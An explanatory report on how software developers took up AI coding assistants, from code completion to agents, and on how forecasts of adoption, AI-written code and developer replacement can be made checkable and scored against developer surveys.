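# How quickly software developers took up AI coding assistants, and how the forecasts fared

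## What AI coding assistants do, and what it means to adopt one

AI coding assistants are tools that help people write, explain, test or change software. They run on language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and program code to predict what comes next. GitHub Copilot, the best known of the early assistants, was released as a preview in June 2021 and suggested code as a programmer typed. *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?*, a survey by the programming-tool maker JetBrains, found that by January 2026, 90% of professional developers regularly used at least one AI tool for coding at work.

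During those years, forecasters predicted how many developers would use the tools, how much code the tools would write, and how much work would need no developer. Whether those forecasts came true depends heavily on what counts as "using" an assistant, which in turn depends on which part of a developer's job the assistant does.

### How a change to software gets made

A program is a set of text files containing instructions that a computer carries out. A team keeps these files, along with a record of every earlier version, in a shared store called a repository. Developers spend much of their working time changing existing programs.

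Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of €50 or more but charges a customer for delivery on an order of exactly €50. She complains, and someone at the shop files the complaint as an issue, an entry in the project's list of things to fix. A developer reads it and looks for the line of code responsible. The line grants free delivery when the total is greater than 50, and correcting it to greater than or equal to 50 takes one extra character.

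Getting that character in front of customers takes more than typing it. The developer first opens a branch, a separate line of work where her edits cannot disturb the main version. She changes the comparison and adds a test, a few lines of code that place a pretend order of exactly €50 and confirm that delivery is free. She runs it with the project's older tests in case the fix has broken something else. Then she opens a pull request, a proposal to bring her change into the main version. Automatic checks run on it, and a colleague reads it. The colleague may ask whether the discount code page has the same mistake, and she answers with another edit. When the colleague approves, one of them merges the change. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many teams keep their repositories, describes this sequence in its beginners' guide. Some repositories require an approving review before anyone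 can merge, according to the guide, while others leave it to habit.

Even then, the customer sees nothing new until the company releases the merged version to the computers that run the shop. Some teams do this automatically within minutes, and others wait for a scheduled date.

### One bug, three kinds of help

Code completion came first. GitHub (2021) presented Copilot, which it developed with OpenAI, as an "AI pair programmer", after the practice of two programmers working at one screen. The tool uses the code the developer is working on to suggest the next line or an entire function (a named block of code that does one job). According to GitHub's instructions, the suggestion appears in grey and the developer presses Tab to accept it. With the delivery bug, the tool helps only after the developer has understood the complaint, worked out that the fault lies in a comparison and found the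 line. Once she deletes the old comparison, the tool may well suggest the right one, and it may fill in the test after she types the test's name, but she does the rest of the work herself.

Chat extended the assistance to diagnosing problems in code. The first sample conversation in OpenAI's (2022) announcement of ChatGPT was a bug fix. A user pasted in some code and said it did not work as expected. ChatGPT's first reply was a request for more context. Its second suggested that the program never closed a channel, which carries messages between parts of a program, and supplied a line to close it. But the pasted code already contained an instruction to close that channel, and the suggested line got a capital letter in the channel's name wrong, which in that programming language makes it a different name. OpenAI warned later in the post that ChatGPT's answers could sound plausible but be incorrect.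 As in this sample, the person using chat typically brings the code, supplies missing context, judges the answer and copies the fix back by hand.

A year later GitHub (2023) gave every Copilot user a chat window in the code editor, where a developer could ask for an explanation, a security check or a set of tests. With the right file open, she can ask why an order of exactly €50 is charged for delivery. A good answer points to the faulty comparison in the code and offers a corrected line and a test. She decides whether to believe the answer and, if she does, applies the correction, runs the tests and opens the pull request.

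A coding agent carries out a programming task itself. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (February 2025) announced a tool that searches and reads code, edits files, writes and runs tests, and sends the result to GitHub. Unlike chat, an agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the outcome (a failed test, say) goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. Anthropic reported that in early testing Claude Code had finished, in a single pass, tasks that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more.

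In GitHub's description of Copilot's version, the developer assigns the issue to Copilot as she would to a colleague. The agent starts a temporary computer in a data centre, copies the repository onto it, searches for the relevant code and adds its changes to a draft pull request as it goes. When it finishes, it tags her for review. If she comments that the test should also cover an order of €49.99, it makes that change too. She makes the request and reads the changes without writing any code herself.

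The companies selling coding agents agreed that it was important for developers to read the code the agents wrote. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), which announced an agent that typically took one to 30 minutes per task, called it essential that users manually review all agent-written code before using it. GitHub also built some safeguards into its agent. By default, the agent could push changes only to branches it had created, and the developer who asked for a pull request could not approve it. The second rule has an effect only if the repository requires approval before merging. Otherwise, a developer can merge the agent's work without reading any of it. Whether the same agent works supervised or unsupervised can therefore depend on a team's settings and habits.

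### When each form arrived

These arrivals are hard to date because most products launch more than once. GitHub (2022) opened Copilot to all individual developers, at $10 a month, after a year in limited preview. GitHub (2025) put Copilot's coding agent into public preview in May, at first for customers on two of its more expensive plans, and extended it to all paying subscribers in September (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent is now generally available*, 2025). Any measure of how quickly developers took up agents has to start from one of those dates, and a four-month difference matters over so short a history.

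| Date | Release | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 29 June 2021 | GitHub Copilot, limited preview | Code completion |
| 21 June 2022 | GitHub Copilot on sale to individuals | Code completion |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT, free research preview | Chat |
| 29 December 2023 | Copilot Chat, for all Copilot users | Chat in the editor |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude Code, limited research preview | Coding agent |
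| 16 May 2025 | Codex cloud agent, research preview | Coding agent |
| 19 May 2025 | Copilot coding agent, public preview | Coding agent |
| 25 September 2025 | Copilot coding agent, all paid plans | Coding agent |
| 2 February 2026 | Codex desktop app | Several agents at once |

*Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) divides the history of two large open-source projects into periods and also starts the agent period in January 2025, partly because of Cursor, a code editor missing from the table above. The turn to agents at the start of 2025 is therefore not just a result of which products the table includes.

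By the last row, the developer's job had shifted again. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* described people supervising several agents in parallel on projects that can last hours, days or weeks. Nine months earlier, the company had described work lasting half an hour at most. This is a vendor's account of its keenest customers, but it shows the upper end of the range. The older forms remain in use, so in 2026 "uses an AI coding assistant" covers both someone who occasionally presses Tab to accept a grey suggestion and someone who runs five agents overnight.

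### The ladder of adoption

Adoption can be divided into seven levels. At the lowest, an employer has bought licences, even if nobody has opened the tool. At the highest, called autonomous delivery, developers release an assistant's work without any person checking it. The example below shows all seven levels for an invented team of 100 developers, all counted in the same week.

| Rung | What counts as adoption | Developers out of 100 |
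|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employer has a licence for them | 100 |
| 2 | They have tried an assistant | 92 |
| 3 | They use one regularly (at least weekly) | 78 |
| 4 | They use one every working day | 51 |
| 5 | They let it write most of their code | 30 |
| 6 | They hand it whole tasks | 18 |
| 7 | They release some of its work unchecked | 2 |

The same team's use of AI can be described accurately in very different ways. A salesman can say that the whole team has adopted it, a journalist that 92% of the developers have used it, and a sceptic that 98% still won't let it ship anything on its own.

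The figure can also depend on the denominator. The 18 developers who hand over whole tasks are 18% of the team, but 23% of its weekly users and 35% of its daily users. A survey that counts companies would record this team's employer as one adopter and would not show the 22 people who don't use the tool in a normal week.

The fifth rung also doesn't measure the share of code written by AI, though the two sound alike. Suppose all 100 developers produce the same amount of code, the 30 on the fifth rung get 70% of theirs from the assistant, and the other 48 weekly users get 25%. The assistant then writes 21 + 12 = 33% of the team's code. If those 48 get only 5% from the assistant, the total falls to about 23%, though no one has changed rungs. The seventh rung needs similar care, since the two developers on it may skip the check only for small scripts that customers will never use.

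Real teams are less tidy than this one. Some developers pay for their own assistant while their employer has no licence, and some give an agent a whole task once a month but otherwise write everything themselves. The rungs are best read as separate questions, because people can reach a later rung without passing through the earlier ones.

Researchers knew about the gap between the lower rungs long before language models. In *The illusory diffusion of innovation*, Fichman and Kemerer (1999) measured the difference between how many organisations had acquired a technology and how many had put it to use, which they called the assimilation gap. The gap was very pronounced for computer-aided software engineering tools, an earlier generation of programming aids. They advised against concluding from sales data that a technology was on its way to wide use. Their definition, which the information-systems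 scholar E. Burton Swanson quotes, allows in principle for a gap between any two stages of take-up, so it also applies between the third rung and the sixth.

GitHub ran into the same problem with its own product. It acknowledges in its documentation that a flat count of active users treats someone who occasionally accepts a completion the same as someone who runs agents all day, which is why it now sorts users into groups. It announced the groups in *Copilot usage metrics API adds cohorts for AI adoption* (2026). A developer joins one by using the relevant features on at least two of the last 28 days. "Code first" users work with completions or with an agent inside the editor. "Agent first" users work with one of the agents that GitHub hosts or supplies outside the editor, and "multi-agent" users work with two or more of them or with the new Copilot app. GitHub classes everyone else as passive.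 It counts licences separately.

This is clearly better than a head count, but the groups match the ladder less neatly than their names suggest. GitHub's *New Copilot usage metrics impact dashboard* (2026) describes the passive group as licensed but not engaged, but according to the documentation, a passive user may regularly ask Copilot questions without applying any edits. An automatic Copilot review of a developer's pull request also counts as use of an agent. A developer whose employer has turned on automatic reviews could therefore become "agent first" by opening pull requests on two days in a month, and would rank above a colleague who has an agent in her editor rewriting files every day. The dashboard figure that GitHub labels "agent adoption" is the percentage of active users who tried an agent in the current month, which is a rung-two measure, although people associate agents with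 rung six.

Official statistics have the same weakness. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) traced European companies' apparent lead over American ones to the wording of the surveys. The European survey covered AI use in a broad range of activities, while the American one covered only its use in producing goods and services. The American rate rose when the question changed. The Federal Reserve (2026) likewise found that adoption rates varied across three American surveys, one each of firms, individuals and executives.

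Each forecast and statistic needs a rung and a stated population before it can be compared with another. Even within JetBrains' survey, the share of respondents fell from 90% for regularly using some AI tool at work to 74% for having adopted tools made specially for developers. A forecast that most developers will "use" assistants by a given year belongs on the second or third rung, so neither the number of licences nor the number of tasks finished by agents can show whether it came true.

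## What was forecast, and how to turn each forecast into a claim that can be checked

A reader needs five things to check a forecast: the population, the measure, the threshold the measure must reach, the date, and the source of the deciding figure. Forecasters call these resolution criteria. *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column on prediction markets, describes them as the small print that defines what counts as the event happening. It also reports that traders use the word "rulescuck" for someone who foresees an event but loses the bet on a technicality.

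The forecast "Most developers will soon use AI" is too vague to check. "Developers" could mean the employees of large companies or everyone who writes code, including hobbyists, and "use" could mean any rung of the ladder from the second up. "Most" sets a threshold, but "soon" doesn't give a date, and the forecast doesn't name a survey, even though two surveys from the same month can fall on opposite sides of 50%. A version that can be checked is "By 31 December 2025, more than half of the professional developers in JetBrains' survey will report using an AI assistant at work every week."

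The forecasts about coding assistants predict how many developers will use the tools, how much code the tools will write, or how much work will need no developer. Each kind of forecast needs its own score, because one can come true without the others. In the invented team of 100, most developers used an assistant every week, but assistants wrote only about a third of the code.

### How many developers would use the tools

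Gartner, a research and advisory company, issued three forecasts of this kind in under two years. In November 2023 it predicted that half of enterprise software engineers would use "ML-powered coding tools" (ML stands for machine learning) by 2027, up from fewer than 5% at the time (Gartner, 2023). In April 2024 it forecast 75% by 2028, up from under 10% in early 2023 (Gartner, 2024). In July 2025 it raised the 2028 figure to 90%, up from under 14% in early 2024 (Gartner, 2025). Gartner sells research and conference places to managers who buy software for large organisations, so it profits from their interest in a trend whichever tool they choose.

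None of the three announcements defines "enterprise software engineer". The term could mean only people whom large companies employ to write software, or it could also include contractors, government staff and people at mid-sized firms. Neither definition covers students or hobbyists, so a survey that includes them measures a different population.

Gartner also did not say how often an engineer has to use the tool to count as a user. Alongside its April 2024 forecast, it published a survey in which 63% of organisations were piloting or deploying AI code assistants, or had already done so, in the third quarter of 2023. But weeks after that quarter ended, it had estimated that under 5% of engineers used them. Both figures can be right, because an organisation counts towards the 63% even if only ten of its people are in a pilot. If the 50% forecast were measured by organisations instead of engineers,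 it would have been true before Gartner published it.

The starting points are odd too. Gartner gave a ceiling of 10% for early 2023 and a lower ceiling of 5% for that November. Both could be correct, since a true figure of 4% fits under both. But if they are read as estimates, they imply that use of the tools fell during the year after ChatGPT's release, which is hard to believe. Gartner may have revised its estimate, or it may have counted different products, since its term changed from "ML-powered coding tools" to "AI code assistants" between the two dates. Either way, these baselines are not a sound basis for calculating a growth rate.

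"By 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. That difference matters because Gartner raised its forecast for 2028 by 15 points in under 15 months. The 50%, 75% and 90% figures could also be either minimums or best estimates. If the true figure were 90% at the start of 2027, all three forecasts would be correct as minimums, but the 50% forecast would be 40 points too low as a best estimate. Most people who say "50% will use it by 2027" probably mean something closer to a best estimate, and a forecaster whose figure turns out far too low has misjudged the pace of adoption even though the threshold was passed.

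A checkable version of the latest forecast would be that at least 90% of developers in organisations with 1,000 or more employees will use an AI assistant at least weekly at the end of 2028. The figure should come from a survey by someone who doesn't sell AI assistants. Gartner didn't set the size limit or the weekly test, so a fair scorer should also show how the result changes without them.

On Metaculus, a website that collects and combines numerical forecasts, a group of questions under JetBrains' name addresses several of these problems in advance. Metaculus' *JetBrains* page ties some of the questions to the company's own survey of developers, which gives a source and a year. But the questions that display a head count had only two to five forecasters each, too few to represent wider opinion. The wording also matters. In Metaculus' *What percentage of developers will agree with the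 statement that AI will* (2025), four people gave a combined forecast that 15.3% of developers would agree that AI will eventually replace human developers. A survey can settle that question exactly, but the result would not show whether AI replaces anyone.

### How much code AI would write

Thomas Dohmke, then chief executive of GitHub, made an early forecast about the share of code written by Copilot in a CNBC interview, which NBC Connecticut carried as *Microsoft's GitHub Copilot AI Is Making Rapid Progress*. DP Tribune's copy, *Microsoft's Copilot AI is making rapid progress* (2022), is dated 14 October 2022. According to the article's opening summary, Copilot could write up to 40% of programmers' code and was heading for as much as 80% within five years. Further down, however, the 80% is the forecast share of Copilot's suggestions that developers would accept. The figure appears only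 in the reporter's paraphrase. Dohmke is quoted as saying of it, "It's not an exact science", and he added that the number would grow tremendously.

A developer's acceptance rate can differ widely from the share of her code that Copilot writes. Suppose she sees 100 one-line suggestions and accepts 40 of them. If she types another 120 lines herself, Copilot has written 40 of 160 lines, or 25%. If she types only ten, it has written 80%. Her acceptance rate is 40% in both cases. "Up to 80%" is also hard to check because, taken literally, it covers every result from zero to 80%.

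Dohmke stated the forecast in his own words the following year, in Freethink's *GitHub CEO says Copilot will write 80% of code "sooner than later"*. The Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reposted the interview on 29 July, so he gave it by then. This time he was clearly measuring code, but he no longer gave a deadline. "80% of the code is going to be written by Copilot", he said, adding that this didn't mean replacing the developer. He had just said the current figure was 46%, which GitHub calculated from the files in which customers had Copilot switched on. If the forecast has the same base, then at a company that writes half its new code in such files, Copilot would write only 40% of all new code. The forecast is also only about Copilot, so code from a rival's agent wouldn't count. Dohmke had an interest in the number because his company sold Copilot. In the CNBC interview, he had compared the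 40% with what employers pay developers to argue that a $10 subscription was "not a relevant cost".

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made his forecast at a public event on 10 March 2025, two weeks after his company released the first preview of Claude Code (transcript in Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Speaking of a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", he said "I think we'll be there in three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". He added in the next sentence that the programmer would still have to specify what the software should do, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

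The deadline for the 90% forecast fell between 10 June and 10 September 2025. The deadline for the second is 10 March 2026 if the twelve months run from the event, which is the natural reading, though "and then in twelve months" could conceivably mean a year after the first milestone. The second forecast is also much weaker, because "we may be" allows for any outcome unless the speaker attaches a probability, whereas "I think we'll be there" is a prediction. This difference was soon lost in a photo caption in Fore's *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (2025), which had Amodei saying that AI would be writing all code by that time next year.

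Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, says he could have meant code at Anthropic, which it treats as the charitable reading, or code across all professional software engineering. A commenter in an online discussion headed *Dario Amodei* doubted that the Anthropic reading was charitable. The commenter argued that companies writing repetitive programs from familiar patterns might get a larger share of their lines from AI than a lab building something new, although Anthropic has extra reasons to use its own product. The context doesn't settle which reading is right. "What we are finding" suggests experience inside the company, but Amodei was answering a question about employment in general.

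Which code to count is just as unclear. Redwood Research distinguishes merged lines from all code that was at all useful, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away. Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines in a week, half of them written by AI, and the AI also writes 4,000 lines of throwaway scripts. AI has then written 50% of the merged code and 90% of all the code. Redwood prefers to count the sort of work that human employees do or might have done, probably measured by what goes into the company's repositories, and to exclude material that AI systems generate for training other AI systems. Merged code seems the best measure, mainly because companies can track it and because it excludes code that nobody kept. Someone in the online discussion wanted to measure economic usefulness instead. That may be closer to what Amodei had in mind, but no company records it.

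The day after Amodei spoke, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, put the share at "more like 20-30% of the code", according to Fore. IBM sells AI software and the work of its own consultants and programmers, so it has reasons to favour both a high forecast and a low one. Krishna gave no date, and he spoke of code that "could get written by AI", which may describe what is possible rather than what companies would do. A figure of 25% in 2025 and 90% in 2030 might fit what both men meant, so it is hard to score their forecasts against each other.

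Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer of Microsoft, which owns GitHub, allowed more time in an episode of the podcast 20VC (2025) dated 31 March. TechSpot reported his forecast as AI producing 95% of code by 2030, and also as a change within five years, which would put the deadline at the end of March 2030. Scott said this "doesn't mean that the AI is doing the software engineering job" and that "authorship is still going to be human". By his usage, a developer who describes a program and lets an agent type it is still the author, so anyone scoring the forecast has to count who produced the lines. If a survey asks developers how much of their code they "wrote", the same person could include the agent's lines or leave them out.

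### How much work would need no developer

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on Joe Rogan's podcast that Meta and other companies would "probably in 2025" have an AI that could work as a mid-level engineer (Fortune, 2025). Later that month he told investors on an earnings call that 2025 would be the year "when it becomes possible to build an AI engineering agent" with the coding and problem-solving abilities of "around a good mid-level engineer" (Meta, 2025; Fortune, 2025). He added that such an agent could become a very large market and would help whichever company built it first. Meta was spending heavily on AI at the time.

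A prototype inside one company would be enough to meet the "possible to build" standard, and outsiders might never hear of it. On the same call, according to Investment Wiki's *Meta Platforms:Quarterly Results/2024 Q4*, Zuckerberg said he did not expect an AI engineer to be "extremely widely deployed" that year, so hiring figures from 2025 can't disprove his forecast. A fair test would give an agent and a group of mid-level engineers the same work from the same company, then compare how much of it each finished to the company's standard.

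Amodei's March 2025 interview also contains a forecast of this kind, which gets much less attention than the one about code. He expected that within two, three or "maybe four" years models would be able to do "anything you can do on a computer", including tasks that take a person months. That includes nearly all of software development, and the deadline falls between March 2027 and March 2029. He also gave his confidence, "maybe 70 or 80 percent", which is unusual for an executive. In January 2026 he shortened the timeline, saying the world might be only six to 12 months from models that could do all software engineering tasks from start to finish, according to an Arabic-language article, مصدر إكس's *هل يلغي الذكاء الاصطناعي وظائف المطورين؟*. Those tasks would include the specifying and designing that he had left to programmers ten months earlier. The new window runs from July 2026 to January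 2027, but he again said only that this "might" happen.

In 2026, the head of SAP, a German company that sells business software, said that human software development might soon end entirely at his company, according to Human Resources Director's *All our human developers could be replaced by AI* (2026). The population and the threshold are clear, because SAP knows whether it employs any developers. The date is vague, since the headline gives only "within a few years". SAP would save a great deal of money if it could make its software without paying people to write it.

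Elon Musk, whose companies develop AI models, expected AI to write machine code directly by the end of 2026, according to Moadel (2026) in *Elon Musk*, under a headline calling coding "dead" by then. Machine code is the numbers that a processor executes. Developers almost never write it themselves, because a program called a compiler translates their code into it. An AI that skipped that step would change how software is made, but someone might still have to decide what the software should do and check that it did so. Hein (2026), in *Will AI Replace Programmers?*, took the forecast to mean that programming itself may become obsolete, which is a much bigger claim than the one about machine code and harder to check.

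The most precise forecast came from a sceptic, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and author of books critical of current AI. At the end of May 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet, and Musk had not replied a week later. Marcus's *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider about AGI* gives the terms (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI as flexible and resourceful as a person). One of his five predictions was that in 2029 AI would not "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a plain-language description or from conversations with a non-expert. Joining existing libraries together (ready-made code that programs borrow) wouldn't count. Marcus would lose only if at least three of the five predictions were wrong, so he could be wrong about code and still win.

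Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI after six years, accepted a similar bet with Marcus. Their terms, published on 30 December 2024, list ten tasks, including the same coding task, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. They agreed on a panel of judges and a limit for each task of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Brundage risks $20,000 to Marcus's $2,000, so he needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. The money goes to charity, so the odds are a looser guide to his beliefs than they would be if his own savings were at stake. Unlike Zuckerberg and Scott, though, he did put a number on his confidence.

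Other sceptics expect slow change without setting such a test. The Redwood Research post gives even odds that the leading AI company will have fully automated its research engineering by about the start of 2032, and calls a date before 2029 plausible, but this forecast covers only one company's specialised staff. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, reject the idea that mass layoffs will follow once AI reaches some level of ability. They argue that AI speeds up the middle of the job, carrying out the work, while deciding what to build and delivering it resist automation in ways that better models alone won't overcome. The two computer scientists have a public position to defend, since they publish under the name *AI as Normal Technology*. Their "won't" has no deadline, so mass replacement could disprove the forecast as early as next year,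 but no number of years without it could confirm the forecast.

### What happens when someone writes the criteria down

A question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions that other users write, shows how much can depend on wording. For *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us*, the programmer James Grugett required an agent that could turn a paragraph of description into a pull request, which he would merge after leaving only a few comments. The whole process had to take under 30 minutes and work "fairly reliably". He settled the question as yes in July 2025, after Claude Code had built a component for his own software. A trader objected that this sounded more like a snippet than a feature. Grugett conceded that people could argue it either way and that the answer depended on what counted as small.

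Manifold's *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?* describes the full routine of a new graduate, from opening a branch to going "back and forth with managers" about requirements. Its creator resolved it as no in January 2026, again with Claude Code in mind, reasoning that it wasn't yet useful to give the tool a junior developer's work and only review the result. One trader objected that the criteria didn't mention usefulness to the creator, who replied that traders had had almost four years to ask for clarification. The same product therefore passed one test and failed another within six months, largely because the second covered more of the job. The creator also took "by 2026" to mean before the year began. On that reading, the deadline for Gartner's "by 2028" forecast is 1 January 2028.

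Rewriting a forecast to make it easier to check can also change what it predicts. In Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, a user said Marcus's "bug-free" standard was untestable and replaced it with a requirement that the program have no more bugs than a human's version would. The rewrite also allows ordinary use of libraries and sets the deadline at the end of 2029. Traders gave the rewritten forecast an 80% chance of coming true. The changes are sensible, since working software of the size Marcus described nearly always has bugs, but an AI could pass the new test and still fail Marcus's.

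A change to a question's terms can also make a forecast harder to fulfil. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario, forecasts that AI will surpass every living person at coding in January 2027. The Manifold question *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* originally concerned coding tasks. A clarification then required an AI that could replace any developer in all technical work, including designing and monitoring systems. Someone who was right about coding could therefore still lose if AI couldn't do the other work.

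Counting jobs avoids these arguments about ability. In a classroom exercise from Stanford (2025), students judge whether fewer people will work as software engineers in 2028 than the 26.9 million who did in 2023. The baseline year is unclear, because the evidence printed beneath the question gives 26.9 million as the figure for 2022. Employment can also fall in a recession, or rise because cheaper software creates more demand, so the number of jobs doesn't measure how much of the work AI does alone.

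### The forecasts side by side

In the table, "unsaid" marks a criterion that the forecaster did not specify in the cited statement. For forecasts about what AI can do, the population is the set of systems or workplaces that would count.

| Forecast | Population | Measure | Threshold | Date | Deciding source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers** | | | | | |
| Gartner, Nov 2023 | Enterprise engineers, undefined | Use of ML-powered tools, frequency unsaid | 50% | By 2027, start or end unsaid | Unsaid |
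| Gartner, Apr 2024 | As above | Use of AI code assistants, frequency unsaid | 75% | By 2028, start or end unsaid | Unsaid |
| Gartner, Jul 2025 | As above | As above | 90% | As above | Unsaid |
| **Code** | | | | | |
| Dohmke, Oct 2022 | Copilot users | Code written or suggestions accepted | Up to 80% | Oct 2027 | Unsaid |
| Dohmke, by Jul 2023 | Unsaid, perhaps files with Copilot on | Code written by Copilot | 80% | Unsaid | Unsaid |
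| Amodei, Mar 2025 | Unsaid | Code, unit unsaid | 90% | Jun to Sep 2025 | Unsaid |
| Amodei, Mar 2025 | Unsaid | Code, unit unsaid | "Essentially all" ("may") | Mar 2026 | Unsaid |
| Krishna, Mar 2025 | Unsaid | Code AI "could" write | 20–30% | Unsaid | Unsaid |
| Scott, Mar 2025 | Unsaid | AI-generated code, unit unsaid | 95% | 2030, month unsaid | Unsaid |
| **Work** | | | | | |
| Marcus, May 2022 | Any AI | Bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines | Not "reliably", rate unsaid | 2029 | Unsaid |
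| Marcus and Brundage, Dec 2024 | AI systems within a cost limit | Ten tasks, one of them coding | Eight of ten | End of 2027 | Panel of judges |
| Zuckerberg, Jan 2025 | Any AI agent | Coding and problem-solving ability | Good mid-level engineer, test unsaid | 2025 | Unsaid |
| Amodei, Mar 2025 | AI models | Anything a person can do on a computer | All of it (70–80% confident) | Mar 2027 to Mar 2029 | Unsaid |
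| *AI 2027*, Apr 2025 | AI systems | Coding ability | Above every living person | Jan 2027 | Unsaid |
| Redwood Research, late 2025 | Leading AI company | Automation of research engineering | Full (50% likely) | Start of 2032 | Unsaid |
| Amodei, Jan 2026 | AI models | Software engineering, start to finish | All tasks ("may") | Jul 2026 to Jan 2027 | Unsaid |
| SAP's chief executive, Jun 2026 | SAP | Software development by people | None ("may") | "Within a few years" | Unsaid |
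| Musk, Jun 2026 | Unsaid | AI writing machine code directly | Unsaid | End of 2026 | Unsaid |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, Jun 2026 | Software engineers | Replacement by AI | No mass layoffs, number unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid |

The last column is almost empty, so the scorer has to choose the source, and should do so before looking at the figures. For the other gaps, the fairest method is to score a forecast twice, on the reading most favorable to the forecaster and on the strictest. If the results match, the gap didn't matter. If they differ, the scorer should report both and say which reading produced each. A forecast that something "may" happen, with no probability attached, can't be wrong on any reading, so it gets no credit when the event happens.

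## Counting users with developer surveys

Gartner and most of the other forecasters didn't specify which source should be used to check their forecasts. For forecasts about the number of users, the natural choice is a survey. Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer website for programmers), JetBrains and DORA (a Google Cloud research programme on how software teams work) each run a large one. Stack Overflow found that 78.5% of respondents used AI in 2025, DORA found 90% in the same year, and JetBrains found 96% in 2026. Much of the variation comes from who responded and how the question was worded.

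### Stack Overflow's count up to 2025

Every year since 2011, Stack Overflow has surveyed people who write code, and it added questions about AI tools in 2023. That year, 44% of respondents used the tools in their development process (Stack Overflow, 2023). The share rose to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026).

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) reports a higher figure for 2025, with 84% of respondents using AI tools or planning to. Respondents chose one of five answers to the question "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?"

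| Answer | All respondents (33,662) | Professional developers (26,004) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, daily | 47.1% | 50.6% |
| Yes, weekly | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| Yes, monthly or infrequently | 13.7% | 12.8% |
| No, but I plan to soon | 5.3% | 4.6% |
| No, and I don't plan to | 16.2% | 14.7% |

Stack Overflow's headline figure of 84% (83.8% before rounding) includes the 5.3% of respondents who planned to use AI tools but did not yet use them. The other 78.5%, which Stack Overflow rounds to 79%, already used AI: 47.1% daily, 17.7% weekly and 13.7% less often. The figure to use for regular use is 64.8%, which combines daily and weekly users, and for use every working day it is 47.1%. Professional developers score slightly higher on every measure, with 80.8% using AI at least occasionally.

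Counting respondents who only plan to use AI also distorts the trend. In 2023, 44% of respondents used AI tools and another 26% planned to soon, which made the headline figure 70%. By 2025 the headline figure had risen by only 14 points while actual use had risen by more than 34, presumably because most of the planners had become users. Fewer than half of respondents used AI tools in 2023 and use was growing fast, but the headline figure made the tools seem already common and slow to spread.

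The 33,662 people in the table are 68.7% of those who took the survey, and the rest skipped the question or had stopped by then. The share of AI users among everyone who took the survey would be 54% if none of the missing people used AI and 85% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, because people abandon long questionnaires for many reasons unrelated to AI. But the 78.5% holds for the whole sample only if the people who didn't answer use AI at about the same rate as those who did.

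### Why the 2026 figure doesn't continue the series

*Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), a chart from the website Our World in Data, tracks Stack Overflow's results for professional developers only and now extends to 2026. Its notes list two changes that make the difference between the last two data points hard to interpret.

Stack Overflow used to ask developers whether they used AI tools in their development process. It now asks which "AI tools or AI agents" they use in their role at work, and they tick each kind that applies or "I don't use AI tools". A developer who uses a chatbot only to tidy her emails could truthfully have answered no to the old question, but she has to tick a box in the new one. The list may also remind people of tools they had forgotten. But someone who uses AI only on weekend projects could have said yes before and should now say no.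 The new wording probably raises the overall figure, since many more people write emails at work than program at weekends.

Stack Overflow also stopped asking respondents whether they were developers by profession. For 2026, Our World in Data counts those who said they "create code as a primary part of" their job. This includes data scientists who write code all day but don't call themselves developers, and excludes heads of development who no longer write code, so the change could raise or lower the figure.

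The 2025 survey had already replaced a plain yes or no with the five answers above, but that change is easier to correct for. An earlier version of the page, also by Our World in Data, describes merging the three "yes" answers into one. Merging answers cannot undo the 2026 changes, so the last step on the chart combines a real change in behaviour with the effects of a new question and a new population. Asking a random half of the respondents the old question would have shown how much each contributed.

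Other percentages from the 2026 survey are easy to mistake for adoption rates. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) attributes what appear to be the same hours to people who use AI daily, which would exclude everyone who uses it less often or never. It also reports that 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents use them every day. Even the questions put to "all respondents" may have missed most non-users. Only 74 of the 14,304 people who answered the question about trust in AI said they were unsure or didn't use it.

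Stack Overflow ran two smaller "pulse" surveys earlier in the year. The February survey, which OpenAI helped design, drew almost 900 respondents and covered how people learn with AI. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 58% of them used AI tools daily, compared with 47% in the 2025 survey. The April survey drew 1,100 respondents and repeated a question about agents. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% used agents, up from 31% in 2025, and 37% used them daily, up from 14%.

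If Stack Overflow had picked those 1,100 people at random, chance would typically have moved the 59% by no more than three points in either direction, so it can't explain a 28-point rise. A different mix of people could explain some of it. Daily use of agents in April ranged from 28% among academic researchers to 52% among software architects, so a sample with more architects and fewer researchers would show a rise even if nobody had changed their habits.

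### JetBrains' two figures of 90%

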